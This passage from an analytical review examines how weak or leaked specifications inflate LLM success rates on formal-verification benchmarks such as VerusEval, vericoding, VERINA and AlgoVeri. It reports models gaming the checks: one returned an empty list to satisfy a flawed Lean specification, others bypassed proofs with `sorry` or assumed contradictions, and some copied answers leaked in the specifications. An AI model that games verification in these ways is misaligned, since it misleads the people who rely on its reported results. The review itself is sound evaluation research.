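The input-output tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Of the contracts that passed, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. By the strictest count, the success rate falls from 51.6% to 21.8%, a loss of 29.8 percentage points, or 58% of the original rate. Each configuration produced one file per task, so these are average rates for a single run.

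Vacuous contracts explain little of the drop, since the check for them flagged only 104 files. But the strictest count also removes contracts that guarantee more than the reference. Verus proved about 69% of the accepted contracts sound, meaning at least as strong as the reference. If only the remaining 31% or so, which Verus could not prove sound, count as failures, the success rate falls to about 36%.

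A more lenient count would exclude only files with concrete evidence against them. Wang and colleagues had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity for 44.7% of the 3,790 files they flagged, and removing only those leaves a success rate of 39%. Even some of these may be harmless, because a contract fails a test if it allows an input that the reference excludes, although Verus has proved that the program meets its postcondition for that input too. On average, the accepted files rejected 96% of the wrong outputs they were tested on but only 77% of the invalid inputs.

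Acceptance is still some evidence that a contract matches its reference. Verus proved 47% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of those in files that failed only at the proof stage. The five models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so newer systems may lose a different share of their successes when rescored.

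### Acceptance rates and contract quality

Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher acceptance rate does not reliably mean better contracts. With GPT-4o and worked examples in the prompt, AutoVerus had more files accepted than StarVerus, but more of its postconditions were always true. With Qwen3-Coder, StarVerus had far more files accepted than VeruSAGE, but the two systems' contracts differed by at most half a percentage point in soundness, completeness and equivalence.

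These comparisons concern the average quality of a contract. Someone choosing a system may care more about how many tasks end with both an accepted proof and a correct contract. Multiplying the published percentages gives an estimate of this for the nine configurations with worked examples. The filtered rate counts files that passed the input-output tests and had a contract that Verus proved equivalent.

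| System | Model | Raw rate | Filtered rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVerus | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 36% | 59% |
| StarVerus | DeepSeek-Chat | 80% | 36% | 55% |
| StarVerus | Qwen3-Coder | 77% | 36% | 54% |
| AutoVerus | GPT-4o | 77% | 35% | 55% |
| StarVerus | GPT-4o | 73% | 32% | 57% |
| StarVerus | Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 30% | 53% |
| VeruSAGE | DeepSeek-Chat | 63% | 30% | 53% |
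| VeruSAGE | Qwen3-Coder | 59% | 29% | 51% |
| AlphaVerus | Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 15% | 48% |

Filtering barely changes the ranking of the systems, but it narrows the gaps between them. Within StarVerus, DeepSeek-Reasoner leads Llama by 24 points before filtering and by six afterwards, and its eight-point lead over DeepSeek-Chat disappears. On this evidence, acceptance rates give a fair idea of which system produces more correct results, but they exaggerate the difference.

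Without worked examples, the raw rate averaged 35% and the filtered rate about 13%, so the share removed rose to 64%. Adding examples therefore increased the number of accepted files and improved their contracts.

### Why a failed comparison is not a proven defect

When Verus rejects one of the four implications, it has only failed to find a proof, and the two contracts may never disagree.

Sometimes a proof fails because the prover is too weak. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote and reviewed contracts for 164 programming exercises in Rocq, an interactive theorem prover similar to Lean. The researchers then asked models to prove that each contract accepted the known correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed every proof for only 50 of the 164 exercises. An evaluator who treated each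 failure as a sign of a bad contract would have rejected 70% of the experts' contracts.

The form of the comparison can also cause a failure. Suppose a model wrote this postcondition for `OddSum`, keeping the precondition `n >= 0`:

```
ensures n >= 0 ==> total == n * n
```

The new postcondition means the same as the original `total == n * n` for every permitted input. But Wang and colleagues compare postconditions without assuming the precondition. If n is −1 and `total` is 7, the new postcondition holds and the original does not, so Verus cannot prove Q ⇒ Q₀. They accept this drawback because comparing this way shows which clause differs.

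*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that contracts generated by LeetProof, a Lean system, matched the intended meaning in 97.4% of 188 VERINA problems. The paper compares postconditions only where the precondition holds. Its rate is far above those in VerusEval, but the tasks, models and prover were all different, so this restriction may explain little of the gap.

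The reference may also be wrong. In VerusEval, 1,599 of the 3,765 files that the comparison flagged had contracts that Verus proved sound but not complete. Such a contract may restrict the output more than the task intended, or the reference may omit something the task requires.

Wang and colleagues looked for references of the latter kind. They used five signals to select 61 of the 762 references. One signal was that a task had at least six accepted contracts, from at least three models, and at least 80% of them appeared to guarantee more than the reference. Two judges compared each selected reference with the behaviour of its program, and an expert reviewed every label. They found 36 candidate defects, of which 20 were missing guarantees. Because the researchers selected suspicious references, the rate of 36 out of 61 can't be used to estimate how common defects are in the other 701.

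One of the 36 belonged to a task to find the smallest number in an array. The reference did not require the result to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted contracts did, so all 11 failed the comparison. After the researchers added the missing guarantee, Verus proved ten of them equivalent. The eleventh failed only because the comparison did not assume that the array was non-empty, so the filter had wrongly rejected all 11.

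*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) checks contracts without a reference. Its Dafny script takes any output that satisfies the contract, calls the method on the same input, and tries to prove that the results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's contract, so the proof can succeed only if the contract permits exactly one output for each input. A method that returns the larger of two numbers fails this test if its contract requires only `max >= a`.

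However, a correct contract for `ShortestList` would fail too, because a collection can contain two different shortest lists. A contract that specifies the wrong answer would pass if the program also returned that answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore separately check the contract's meaning against the original request.

### Running contracts on right and wrong outputs

An evaluator can also test a contract on examples. A Verus postcondition is a logical statement, so a computer cannot normally run it. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Post2Exe, a tool that translates postconditions into ordinary Rust code. The translated postcondition takes an input and an output, and should return true for every right output and false for every wrong one. For `ShortestList`, it would correctly accept [3] but also accept [9], which exposes the missing guarantee.

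VeriContest consists of 1,006 competitive-programming problems. On average, each has 246 right outputs and 2,255 wrong ones. Xie and colleagues produced the wrong outputs by planting bugs in correct programs and by altering correct answers directly. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's own postconditions, and people reviewed the rest, which used features such as statements about infinitely many values. (The tool also exposed gaps in 60 of the benchmark's draft postconditions.)

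Preconditions get a different check, in which Verus has to prove that the generated precondition is equivalent to the reference. If the proof fails, an expert compares the two.

One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search program, but its only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which allows any pair of numbers. Verus accepted the file and the program passed all its tests. VeriContest did not count this as a success, although a benchmark that counts every accepted file would have.

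In the contract-writing task, 57.2% of GPT-5.5's contracts and 27.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's passed both checks. Many of the others were not valid Verus. Among the contracts without syntax errors, about 17% of GPT-5.5's and 58% of Opus 4.7's failed. Some of those that failed were too strict.

When the models had to write the contract, program and proof together, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 3.6% of the problems. Xie and colleagues don't report how many of its files Verus accepted, but their error analysis lets us estimate an upper limit. About 81% of the failures were syntax errors or failed proofs, which Verus would have rejected, so it could have accepted at most about 22% of the files. Counting every accepted file as a success would therefore have overstated this model's success rate by a factor of about six at most.

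Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty with proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the programs correct for all 1,007 problems in the version they used. The benchmark supplied the contracts, so the result doesn't show whether newer models write better ones. But if proofs are no longer an obstacle, more files with weak contracts could be accepted.

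*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how often generated contracts are too permissive. In the study, AI agents wrote contracts for 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The table shows how many contracts accepted every valid case, and how many of those also rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

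| Model | Accepts all valid cases | Also rejects all invalid ones | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

These shares are smaller than the 58% in VerusEval, where the check also removed contracts that were too strict or that Verus couldn't prove equivalent. The agents had three valid examples to test their drafts on but no invalid ones, which may have made permissive contracts more likely.

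Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own contracts, and it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. This matters for other published scores. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) reports that its system wrote correct contracts for 86.6% of VERINA problems, but a language model judged some complex contracts.

Tests miss some weak contracts as well. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened contracts that were equivalent to their references. Their input-output tests caught 90% of the postconditions with a loosened comparison, but only 73% of those missing a whole clause, the kind of gap found in `ShortestList`. VeriContest has many more wrong outputs per problem, so it may miss fewer weak contracts.

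### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

A weak contract can let a wrong program pass verification, and hidden tests may then catch the error. Vempaty and colleagues measured this with their VCG system, which can compile its Dafny programs into Rust. They drew ten samples for each problem in two benchmarks, MBPP-Rust and the LeetCode part of VeriContest, and counted a sample as fully verified only if Dafny accepted every component.

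| Samples | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode) |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 (51.9%) | 1,545 (22.5%) |
| Fully verified and passed hidden tests | 956 (46.0%) | 1,316 (19.2%) |
| Also passed the contract checks | Not reported | 535 (7.8%) |

The hidden tests removed 124 verified samples on MBPP-Rust (11.48%) and 229 on VeriContest (14.82%). Any of these samples may have failed because its contract permitted a wrong answer, but Vempaty and colleagues also mention errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that passes test inputs to the program, and in the tests themselves. A correct program might also run out of time or memory. Their totals don't separate these causes, so 11.48% and 14.82% are not rates of weak contracts.

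Hidden-test failures may undercount weak contracts, because a correct program passes its tests however little its contract guarantees. Claude Opus 4.7's search program is an example. When Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full end-to-end checks to the 1,316 samples that had passed the hidden tests, 535 passed. Together, the hidden tests and the contract checks removed 65% of the fully verified samples.

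The end-to-end checks include Post2Exe, but they also require a precondition equivalent to the reference precondition. In the search problem, the reference limits the array to 100,000 elements and the numbers to between −1 billion and 1 billion. Dafny's integers have no maximum size, so a Dafny program may not need those limits. A contract that left them out would cover more inputs than the task requires, but it would still fail. The published total does not separate such failures from those caused by weak postconditions, so it is unclear how many of the 781 rejected contracts specified too little.

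## Benchmark specifications that are too weak or wrong

A benchmark that supplies the contract stops a model from writing a weak one, but the supplied contract may itself be weak. In one task from the September 2025 vericoding benchmark, the model has to write a Lean function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification requires the result to be in order and to meet this condition, where `l` is the original list:

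```
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)
```

The empty list meets this condition whatever `l` is. No number appears in the empty list, whether once or more, so both sides of the `↔` are false for every x. One of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. The condition should also have required every number in `l` to appear in the result. The model broke no rule, so a search for bypass constructs or edits would find nothing wrong with the file.

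### What the validator can catch

The benchmark's validator searches every attempt for bypass patterns. If it finds one, the model tries again, provided it has attempts left. The patterns came from known tricks and from cheating that Bursuc and colleagues noticed during their experiments. They also expected models to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, commenting out the contract in between, but this never happened.

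The Lean prompt allowed a temporary `sorry` in early attempts so that the model could get feedback on the rest of a proof. Counting the attempts the validator rejected would therefore exaggerate how often models tried to cheat. Rejected attempts used up a turn but did not count toward the published success rate.

The validator cannot catch faults in the supplied specification. Many of these faults arose because Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Another model compared each translation with its source, and people read a random sample, in which a handful of specifications had trivial solutions.

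Some of these specifications were incomplete before translation. In a Lean task on convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, both the original contract and its Verus translation specify only the length of the result. In a Dafny task about reading a grid, several text-processing functions in the source had no bodies. The translating model gave the Verus versions placeholder bodies that return the word "dummy", and replaced a detailed precondition with one that is always true.

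### What the hand inspection found

Bursuc and colleagues read five successes for each language and source. They found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were badly translated. They do not give the total number of files. Five files from each of eight sources in three languages would make 120, or 125 if they also sampled FVAPPS, which exists only in Lean. With 120 files, the percentages correspond to about 11 weak specifications and 18 bad translations.

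With no cheating in 120 files, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5% on the equally weighted average cheating rate for the whole pool. For the 40 files in one language, the bound is 7.5%.

The table shows what happens to the nine-model unions if the two percentages apply equally to every language.

| Language | Best single model | Model union | Union without weak specifications | Union without weak or badly translated ones |
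|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 75% | 62% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 40% | 34% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 24% | 20% |

The larger discount would lower the best single models' success rates to about 51%, 23% and 14%. Even if the 120 files were a simple random sample, the true share of problem specifications could be from 17% to 33%, which would put the Dafny union between 55% and 68%. A bad translation can also make a task harder than the original, and a success on such a task should count in full.

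### Why one discount does not fit all three languages

In Dafny, the readers reported only redundant lemmas and some trivial solutions to weak specifications. Verus had many weak specifications that came from translation, while some of Lean's were already weak in the original sources. If all 18 bad translations were in Verus and the 11 weak specifications were spread evenly, the Verus union would fall to about 20%, while Dafny would keep 75% and Lean 24%. This split is only an illustration, because Bursuc and colleagues' paper doesn't break the percentages down by language.

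The sample also gave every source the same weight, regardless of how many of its tasks the models had solved. The paper's example of bad Verus translations is BigNum, a set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. The models together solved three of its 62 Verus tasks, about 0.3% of all Verus successes, but BigNum makes up an eighth of the Verus sample. NumpyTriple, a set based on a numerical library's documentation, supplied about a third of the Verus successes and also makes up an eighth of the sample.

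Sampling outputs rather than tasks may have introduced another bias. A task that all nine models solved had nine chances of being selected, although it counts only once in the union. Trivial tasks are the most likely to have many solvers, so the sample may contain too many weak specifications.

Even with an accurate discount, the rescored rate depends on how faulty tasks are counted. In the table, they stay in the total and count as failures, so the rate is the share of all tasks for which a model produced the intended kind of solution. Measuring how well the models do on sound tasks would require excluding every faulty task, including those that no model solved.

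That second calculation gives a much smaller fall. If the models solved every faulty task, dropping these tasks would lower the Dafny union from 82.2% to 78%, the Verus union to 38% and the Lean union to 22%. The rates would stay the same if faults were equally common among solved and unsolved tasks, and would rise if faults were more common among unsolved tasks.

Outsiders may already be able to do this second calculation by matching a list of faulty tasks against the outcomes of all 55,397 runs, which Bursuc and colleagues released along with their inspection reports. To recheck the submissions, outsiders would need the programs and proofs, which the guide to the release does not mention. Without them, they would have to rerun the experiments, which originally cost about $25,000.

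### Answers inside the specification

Even a strong contract can leave the model almost nothing to do. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model on Dafny tasks from the vericoding project. A program earned 1 point if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, provided it passed a check for altered contracts and bypass constructs. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

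Tan then read the outputs for five of the held-back tasks. In one, the contract required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. Another contained the whole answer, as this shortened version shows:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method Farm(a: int, b: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{ area := RemainingFarmArea(a, b); }
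```

The task supplies everything except the last line. The program returns the only result the contract permits, so it is a correct program with a valid proof, but the model did not have to work out the formula.

Tan's first experiment used 883 tasks, the same number Bursuc and colleagues had from that source before their checks removed 206. Some of the worst examples may therefore never have counted towards the published rate. But similar tasks remained, including a Dafny task printed in the vericoding paper. It contains a function that counts the multiples of k between two numbers, and its contract requires the result to equal that function's value.

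Bursuc and colleagues try to limit such leaks by marking some functions as `ghost`, so that proofs can refer to them but the finished program cannot call them. A model can still copy the formula, and some leakage is unavoidable because the clearest way to describe a simple calculation is often to write it out.

Whether a leaked answer inflates a success rate depends on what the rate is for. Someone who wants correct software has no reason to reject the farm program, but someone measuring how well models can program does, because it is one of the elementary tasks that Zhao and colleagues blame for high scores.

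Tan later had a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, score all 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract expressed the intended problem, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks, or 49%, passed a filter based on these scores. The source used in the first experiment lost the largest share, keeping 196 of 677 tasks. The filter removed far more than the hand inspection's 24%, partly because it also rejected tasks for being too easy.

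The published rates for each source still set a lower limit on the success rate after such a filter. They imply that the nine models left about 460 Dafny tasks unsolved. Even if all of those were among the 1,149 tasks that Tan kept, the models would have solved about 60% of the filtered set. Tan offers the filtered benchmark on request, so anyone could calculate the exact figure by matching its tasks to the released outcomes.

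### A check against copied answers

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a related check on VERINA, the Lean benchmark of 189 tasks. It found that the specifications often leaked solutions, although Ye and colleagues, who created VERINA, wrote that they had designed the specifications so that a model could not use them directly as solutions. In one task, the program has to count the numbers below a threshold, and the specification contains a complete Lean expression for that count. A model solved the task by copying the expression.

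They translated the tasks into a Dafny-like language built on Lean, rather than rewriting the specifications, and required programs to compute their results with loops and mutable variables. A second language model rejected programs that used a ready-made function for the main calculation. GPT-5's success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9% after they introduced this check, a loss of 23 points, or 31% of the successes.

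Besides copied answers, the check rejects programs that call a suitable library function when the specification contains no such expression, even though many programmers would consider that good practice. The 31% is therefore not the share of copied answers. The two rates also come from separate runs, so the second run faced a stricter test and may also have produced different programs.

Gloeckle and colleagues also describe a weak specification of their own. They asked for Heapsort, a fast sorting method, and supplied contracts for its three parts. The model's program passed verification, but it contained a second, slower sorting method. The contract for one part did not guarantee that it left the rest of the array unchanged, so the model could not rely on that and sorted the array again. The output was correctly sorted, and only a person reading the code noticed the problem. After the researchers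 added the missing guarantee, the model produced and verified a proper Heapsort.

### Aristotle's 96.8% on VERINA

At least two of VERINA's creators reviewed each task, and each specification had to accept a set of correct examples and reject a set of incorrect ones. However, the creators wrote proofs for only 46 of the 189 tasks, so they had not proved that the reference programs for the other 143 met their contracts.

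In the original 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's o3 did best among the general-purpose models, proving 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. By December of that year, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported a score of 96.8% for the company's theorem prover, Aristotle. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that the system proved 160 statements and disproved another 23 by finding counterexamples.

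The headline figure of 183 out of 189 tasks (96.8%) counts both proofs and disproofs. Aristotle proved the program correct in only 160 tasks (84.7%), and this is the figure to compare with earlier scores, which counted only proofs. A disproof is useful because it shows that a program and its contract disagree on at least one input, but it does not produce verified code. The headline figure is still a fair indication of Aristotle's strength as a prover, because Aristotle proved 96.4% of the 166 statements it did not disprove.

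Gloeckle and colleagues caution that, without a check for leaks or access to the results, nobody can tell how much Aristotle's score reflects progress in writing code. But Aristotle was proving statements about existing programs, so it could not have copied programs from the specifications. A leak could still have helped if the reference program closely resembled its contract, because the proof would then be short.

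The 23 disproofs show that 12% of the tasks contain an error, but not whether the program or the contract is at fault. In a stronger test, Gloeckle and colleagues asked models to prove that some permitted input has no acceptable output, which would mean that no program could satisfy the contract. The models proved this for 12 tasks, so at most 177 of the 189 tasks can have a verified program.

Those 12 proofs also count as successes in Gloeckle and colleagues' own results. Their best system, which used Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.1%, or 140 tasks. It wrote verified programs for 128 of those tasks, and the other 12 were disproofs. The 128 programs cover 67.7% of the benchmark, or 72.3% of the 177 tasks that might be possible.

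### CLEVER's two proofs

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter acceptance rule. The model must prove its specification equivalent to the hidden reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. A task counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. The first models tested solved at most one of the 161 tasks, partly because tasks with an easy first proof tended to have a hard second one. With a proof-search system, Claude 3.7 proved 14 programs correct, but that count covers only the second half of the task.

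Thakur and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by writing specifications that Lean cannot run as programs. The specification for the Fibonacci numbers, for instance, gives the first two numbers and a rule that each later one is the sum of the two before it. Gloeckle and colleagues object that a model can easily turn such rules back into a program. The objection is fair, although there may be no other natural way to define the Fibonacci numbers.

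CLEVER's specifications were meant to rule out trivial solutions, but a model solved one of its tasks with an empty list. Bursuc and colleagues dropped the benchmark's requirement to write a specification and asked nine models for only the program and its proof. Together, the models solved 13 of the 161 tasks. If the empty-list solution is one of the 13, removing it lowers the combined success rate from 8.1% to 7.5%.

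Claude Opus 4.5 later solved 62.1% of the tasks in Gloeckle and colleagues' version of CLEVER. That version supplies the specification and corrects some of the errors in the original, so the result isn't comparable with the original rate of 1 in 161.

### FVAPPS and the Lean headline

FVAPPS is a collection of 4,715 Lean tasks whose specifications came from an automated pipeline. Thakur and colleagues criticise it because some of its tasks accept a program that always returns zero. Bursuc and colleagues used 4,006 of these tasks in their vericoding project but reported them separately from their headline figure, on the grounds that the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

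The researchers left FVAPPS, the source they trusted least, out of the Lean success rates. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. At least one model solved 41.8% of the FVAPPS tasks, compared with 26.8% of the others. Because FVAPPS makes up nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks, including it would have raised GPT-5's Lean rate to about 31% and the combined rate for all models to about 36%. Any discount applied to the 26.8% for weak specifications should take this exclusion into account.

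FVAPPS also comes with unit tests, which could expose some of the trivial programs. According to the main text of the vericoding paper, the researchers did not run the tests in these experiments, but an appendix suggests that they did.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Some specification errors make scores too low. If a contract has an impossible postcondition, no program that returns a result can meet it, so the task looks exactly like one that was too hard for the models. An impossible precondition has the opposite effect, because it lets any program pass.

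A programmer found several defective tasks while translating vericoding tasks into SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes a first set of 26 tasks, all with reference solutions that the prover accepted. A later post, *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, lists four tasks with contradictory postconditions and one that was impossible because of supporting code the model could not edit. The post does not give the number of tasks translated by then, so the five cases do not give an error rate.

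The post also describes a task on cumulative products that eight of nine models solved in Dafny and none solved in Verus or Lean. The programmer attributes this to integer size limits in the translated versions, which repeated multiplication can quickly exceed. That explanation fits Verus, but Lean's ordinary integers, like Dafny's, have no size limit, so something else probably went wrong in Lean. The programmer recommends giving the model a known correct solution. If the verifier still rejects the result, the problem is in the task or the prover.

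Correcting such errors doesn't always raise the score by much, since the provers solved few of the Lean mathematics problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired. Corrections could raise the score more in CLEVER, where Sosso and colleagues found faults in about half of the references.

The vericoding paper's quality checks flagged 177 of the 2,166 Verus tasks for confusing the mathematical types used in proofs with those a running program can use. Of these, 150 came from translated DafnyBench programs. In Lean, 49 of the 62 BigNum tasks depend on a definition with no body. The flagged tasks may not all be impossible, but if all 177 Verus tasks were, dropping them would raise the Verus union from 44.3% to about 48%.

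## The same tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean, before and after filtering

Contracts in the vericoding benchmark vary in strength between languages, so its success rates cannot show whether a stricter check lowers them more in Dafny than in Lean. AlgoVeri suits that comparison better because its 77 textbook algorithms have matching contracts in all three languages, and Zhao and colleagues report how many tasks each model solved before and after a second check.

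### Matching contracts

The tasks range from sorting to balanced search trees, network flow and Gaussian elimination. One asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest increasing sequence you can get by deleting numbers from a list. For [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], the answer is 3, the length of the subsequence 3, 4, 5. In every language, the contract requires that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer, so a program that returns the wrong length fails.

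Experts in formal verification wrote and compared the contracts by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, they also used Lean to check that no clause contradicted itself and that dropping any clause would allow unwanted results. For instance, a sorting program could return any sorted list if the contract had no clause requiring it to keep the original elements.

The contracts mean the same thing in all three languages, but the same task is harder in Verus and Lean than in Dafny because of machine integers in Verus and manual proof steps in Lean.

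### How the judge decides

The model receives a description and a contract, writes the program and proof, and can revise them using the verifier's errors. Each model had 15 rounds of this. Once the verifier accepts a file, a language model judge reads the description and the file, writes an analysis, and answers yes or no. The judge runs only after the repair rounds, so the rescored results probably understate what the models could have done with its feedback.

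The judge must reject a correct program if it uses a different method from the one in the description. Its prompt gives the example of a bubble sort where the description specified quicksort. It must also reject programs that call ready-made library functions or use tricks such as `sorry`, `admit` and empty function bodies.

The judge does not receive the original task file, so it can detect an altered contract only by comparing the contract with the description. In Lean, some of the supplied files already contain `sorry`, which the benchmark's creators used to skip termination proofs for definitions. A judge told to look for `sorry` might attribute these to the model and unfairly reject its solution.

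### Results in all three languages

The table converts the published percentages into tasks out of 77. Each cell gives the number of tasks with an accepted file, the number that also passed the judge, and the share removed. The open-weight models, in the last four rows, had ten separate passes of 15 rounds, while the others had one.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 → 31 (28%) | 20 → 19 (5%) | 7 → 6 (14%) |
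| GPT-5 mini | 32 → 23 or 24 (25–28%) | 6 → 5 (17%) | 4 → 4 (0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 → 22 (35%) | 10 → 8 (20%) | 20 → 11 (45%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 → 23 (8%) | 10 → 10 (0%) | 5 → 5 (0%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27 → 26 (4%) | 9 → 8 (11%) | 4 → 4 (0%) |
| Devstral 2 | 26 → 14 (46%) | 11 → 10 (9%) | 5 → 5 (0%) |

(The filtered Dafny rate for GPT-5 mini, 30.47%, does not correspond to a whole number of tasks.)

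The judge removed 28% of Gemini's successes in Dafny. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 15%, which is the fall in the model's success rate in percentage points.

Across the six models, the judge removed about 25% of the successes in Dafny, 9% in Verus and 22% in Lean. The share removed also varied widely between models, so no single correction fits all the results. In Lean, GPT-OSS accounted for nine of the ten successes removed, and the other five models lost only one of their 25.

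Filtering also changes some model rankings in Dafny. GPT-OSS leads Qwen3-Next by seven tasks before filtering and trails it by four afterwards, although both had the same number of passes and repair rounds. Devstral goes from one task ahead of Qwen3-235B to nine behind. The order of the languages stays the same for every model, but GPT-OSS solves ten more tasks in Lean than in Verus before filtering and only three more afterwards.

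The share of successes that the judge removed also depends on the number of passes. With a single pass, the judge removed 27% to 36% of each open-weight model's Dafny successes. With ten passes, the share fell to 8% and 4% for the two Qwen models, stayed at 35% for GPT-OSS and rose to 46% for Devstral. The Qwen models presumably found acceptable solutions on later passes for most of the tasks where the judge had rejected an earlier one. For Devstral, extra passes mostly added tasks that it solved only in ways the judge rejected.

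Some of the improvement may instead come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves one bad file in ten, and a model submits ten bad files for the same task, the chance that at least one is approved is about 65%.

### Two causes behind one verdict

Zhao and colleagues found two kinds of failure in the outputs. In some, the model had bypassed the proof by assuming a contradiction or using `sorry`. In others, it had written and verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as union-find without path compression.

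Union-find tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another, and following the pointers leads to an item that represents the whole group. Path compression redirects every item visited during a search straight to that representative, so the next search is shorter. A version without path compression returns the same answers, but more slowly.

The judge gives the same "no" in both cases. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many rejections each cause explains, which model acted as judge, or how often it was wrong. The drop is therefore not a cheating rate. Anywhere from none to all of Gemini's 12 lost Dafny tasks could involve bypasses.

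The judge approved Gemini's solutions to 19 of the 20 Verus tasks, so it does not reject good solutions indiscriminately. It may still miss some bypasses, because its prompt names only a few tricks and leaves it to recognise the rest. The prompts for the models prohibit a longer list of constructs, including `assume`, `axiom` and `{:extern}`.

Running a mechanical check for bypass constructs before the judge would separate the two causes, although in Lean the check would have to account for any `sorry` in the supplied file. Evaluators would also have to agree on what counts as a bypass. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which uses the same Lean contracts, rejects proofs that trust compiled code, but *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows the older axioms for compiled evaluation on the same tasks.

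### Correct programs that use the wrong algorithm

Whether a simpler algorithm makes a success rate misleading depends on what the rate is meant to measure. For example, union-find without path compression meets its contract, and the proof covers every permitted input. This solution should count if the rate is the share of tasks with a correct, verified program, but not if it measures whether a model can implement and verify a particular textbook algorithm. A solution that bypasses the proof should not count in either case.

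The judge's rule can exclude a better program. One of AlgoVeri's printed examples is a linear search, which checks the items of a sorted list one by one. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the list, would meet the same contract in far fewer steps, but a judge that followed its prompt exactly would reject it for using the wrong method.

Still, efficiency is a legitimate requirement. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes satisfy AlgoVeri's contracts with programs whose running time grows exponentially. For example, a program could find the longest increasing subsequence by trying every subsequence. A list of 30 numbers has more than a billion subsequences, whereas a standard method needs at most a few hundred comparisons.

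In Lean, a model might not have to write a program that runs. Once it has proved that a number with the right property exists, it can use `Classical.choose` to define the result as "such a number" without giving a method for finding it. This relies only on a standard axiom, so the list of axioms behind the proof would show nothing suspicious. But Lean requires such definitions to be labelled `noncomputable`, which makes them easy to find. Li, Yang and colleagues forbid their agents to use this construct in place of an algorithm.

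They also add a sentence to each task that states the expected algorithm or running time. A solution counts only if Lean accepts it and it follows that instruction. Under these rules, the systems they tested solved between 24 and 37 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. There is no count of solutions that Lean accepted but that didn't follow the instruction, so these results do not show how much the rule lowers the number of solved tasks.

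Even an explicit instruction leaves room for interpretation. One AlgoVeri task is to delete an item from a red-black tree, a search tree that stays balanced so that each operation follows only a short path. The P³ system solved it by rebuilding the tree, which reduced the proof to showing that the right items were still there. This counted as a success, but a stricter judge could reasonably have rejected it, because rebuilding has to handle every remaining item and gives up the main advantage of the data structure.

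*AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary code generation, relies less on such judgments. Each problem specifies time and memory limits, which running times are too slow, and stress tests meant to catch programs that slow. In one example, a program must handle N items and Q updates in time proportional to (N + Q) log N, and a method that takes N × Q steps fails. Under limits like these, a binary search would pass in place of a linear one and an exponential program would fail, regardless of what either algorithm was called.

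### Verified programs that run out of time

Breen and colleagues measured how often verified programs are too slow to use. Besides DafnyBench, they tested AxDafny on LCB-Pro-Dafny, 250 programming-competition problems for which they wrote Dafny contracts. For the easy and medium problems, they compiled the verified solutions into Python and ran them on the competition tests with the original time limits.

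| Problems | Tasks | Verified | Passed the tests | Exceeded the time limit | Exceeded the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
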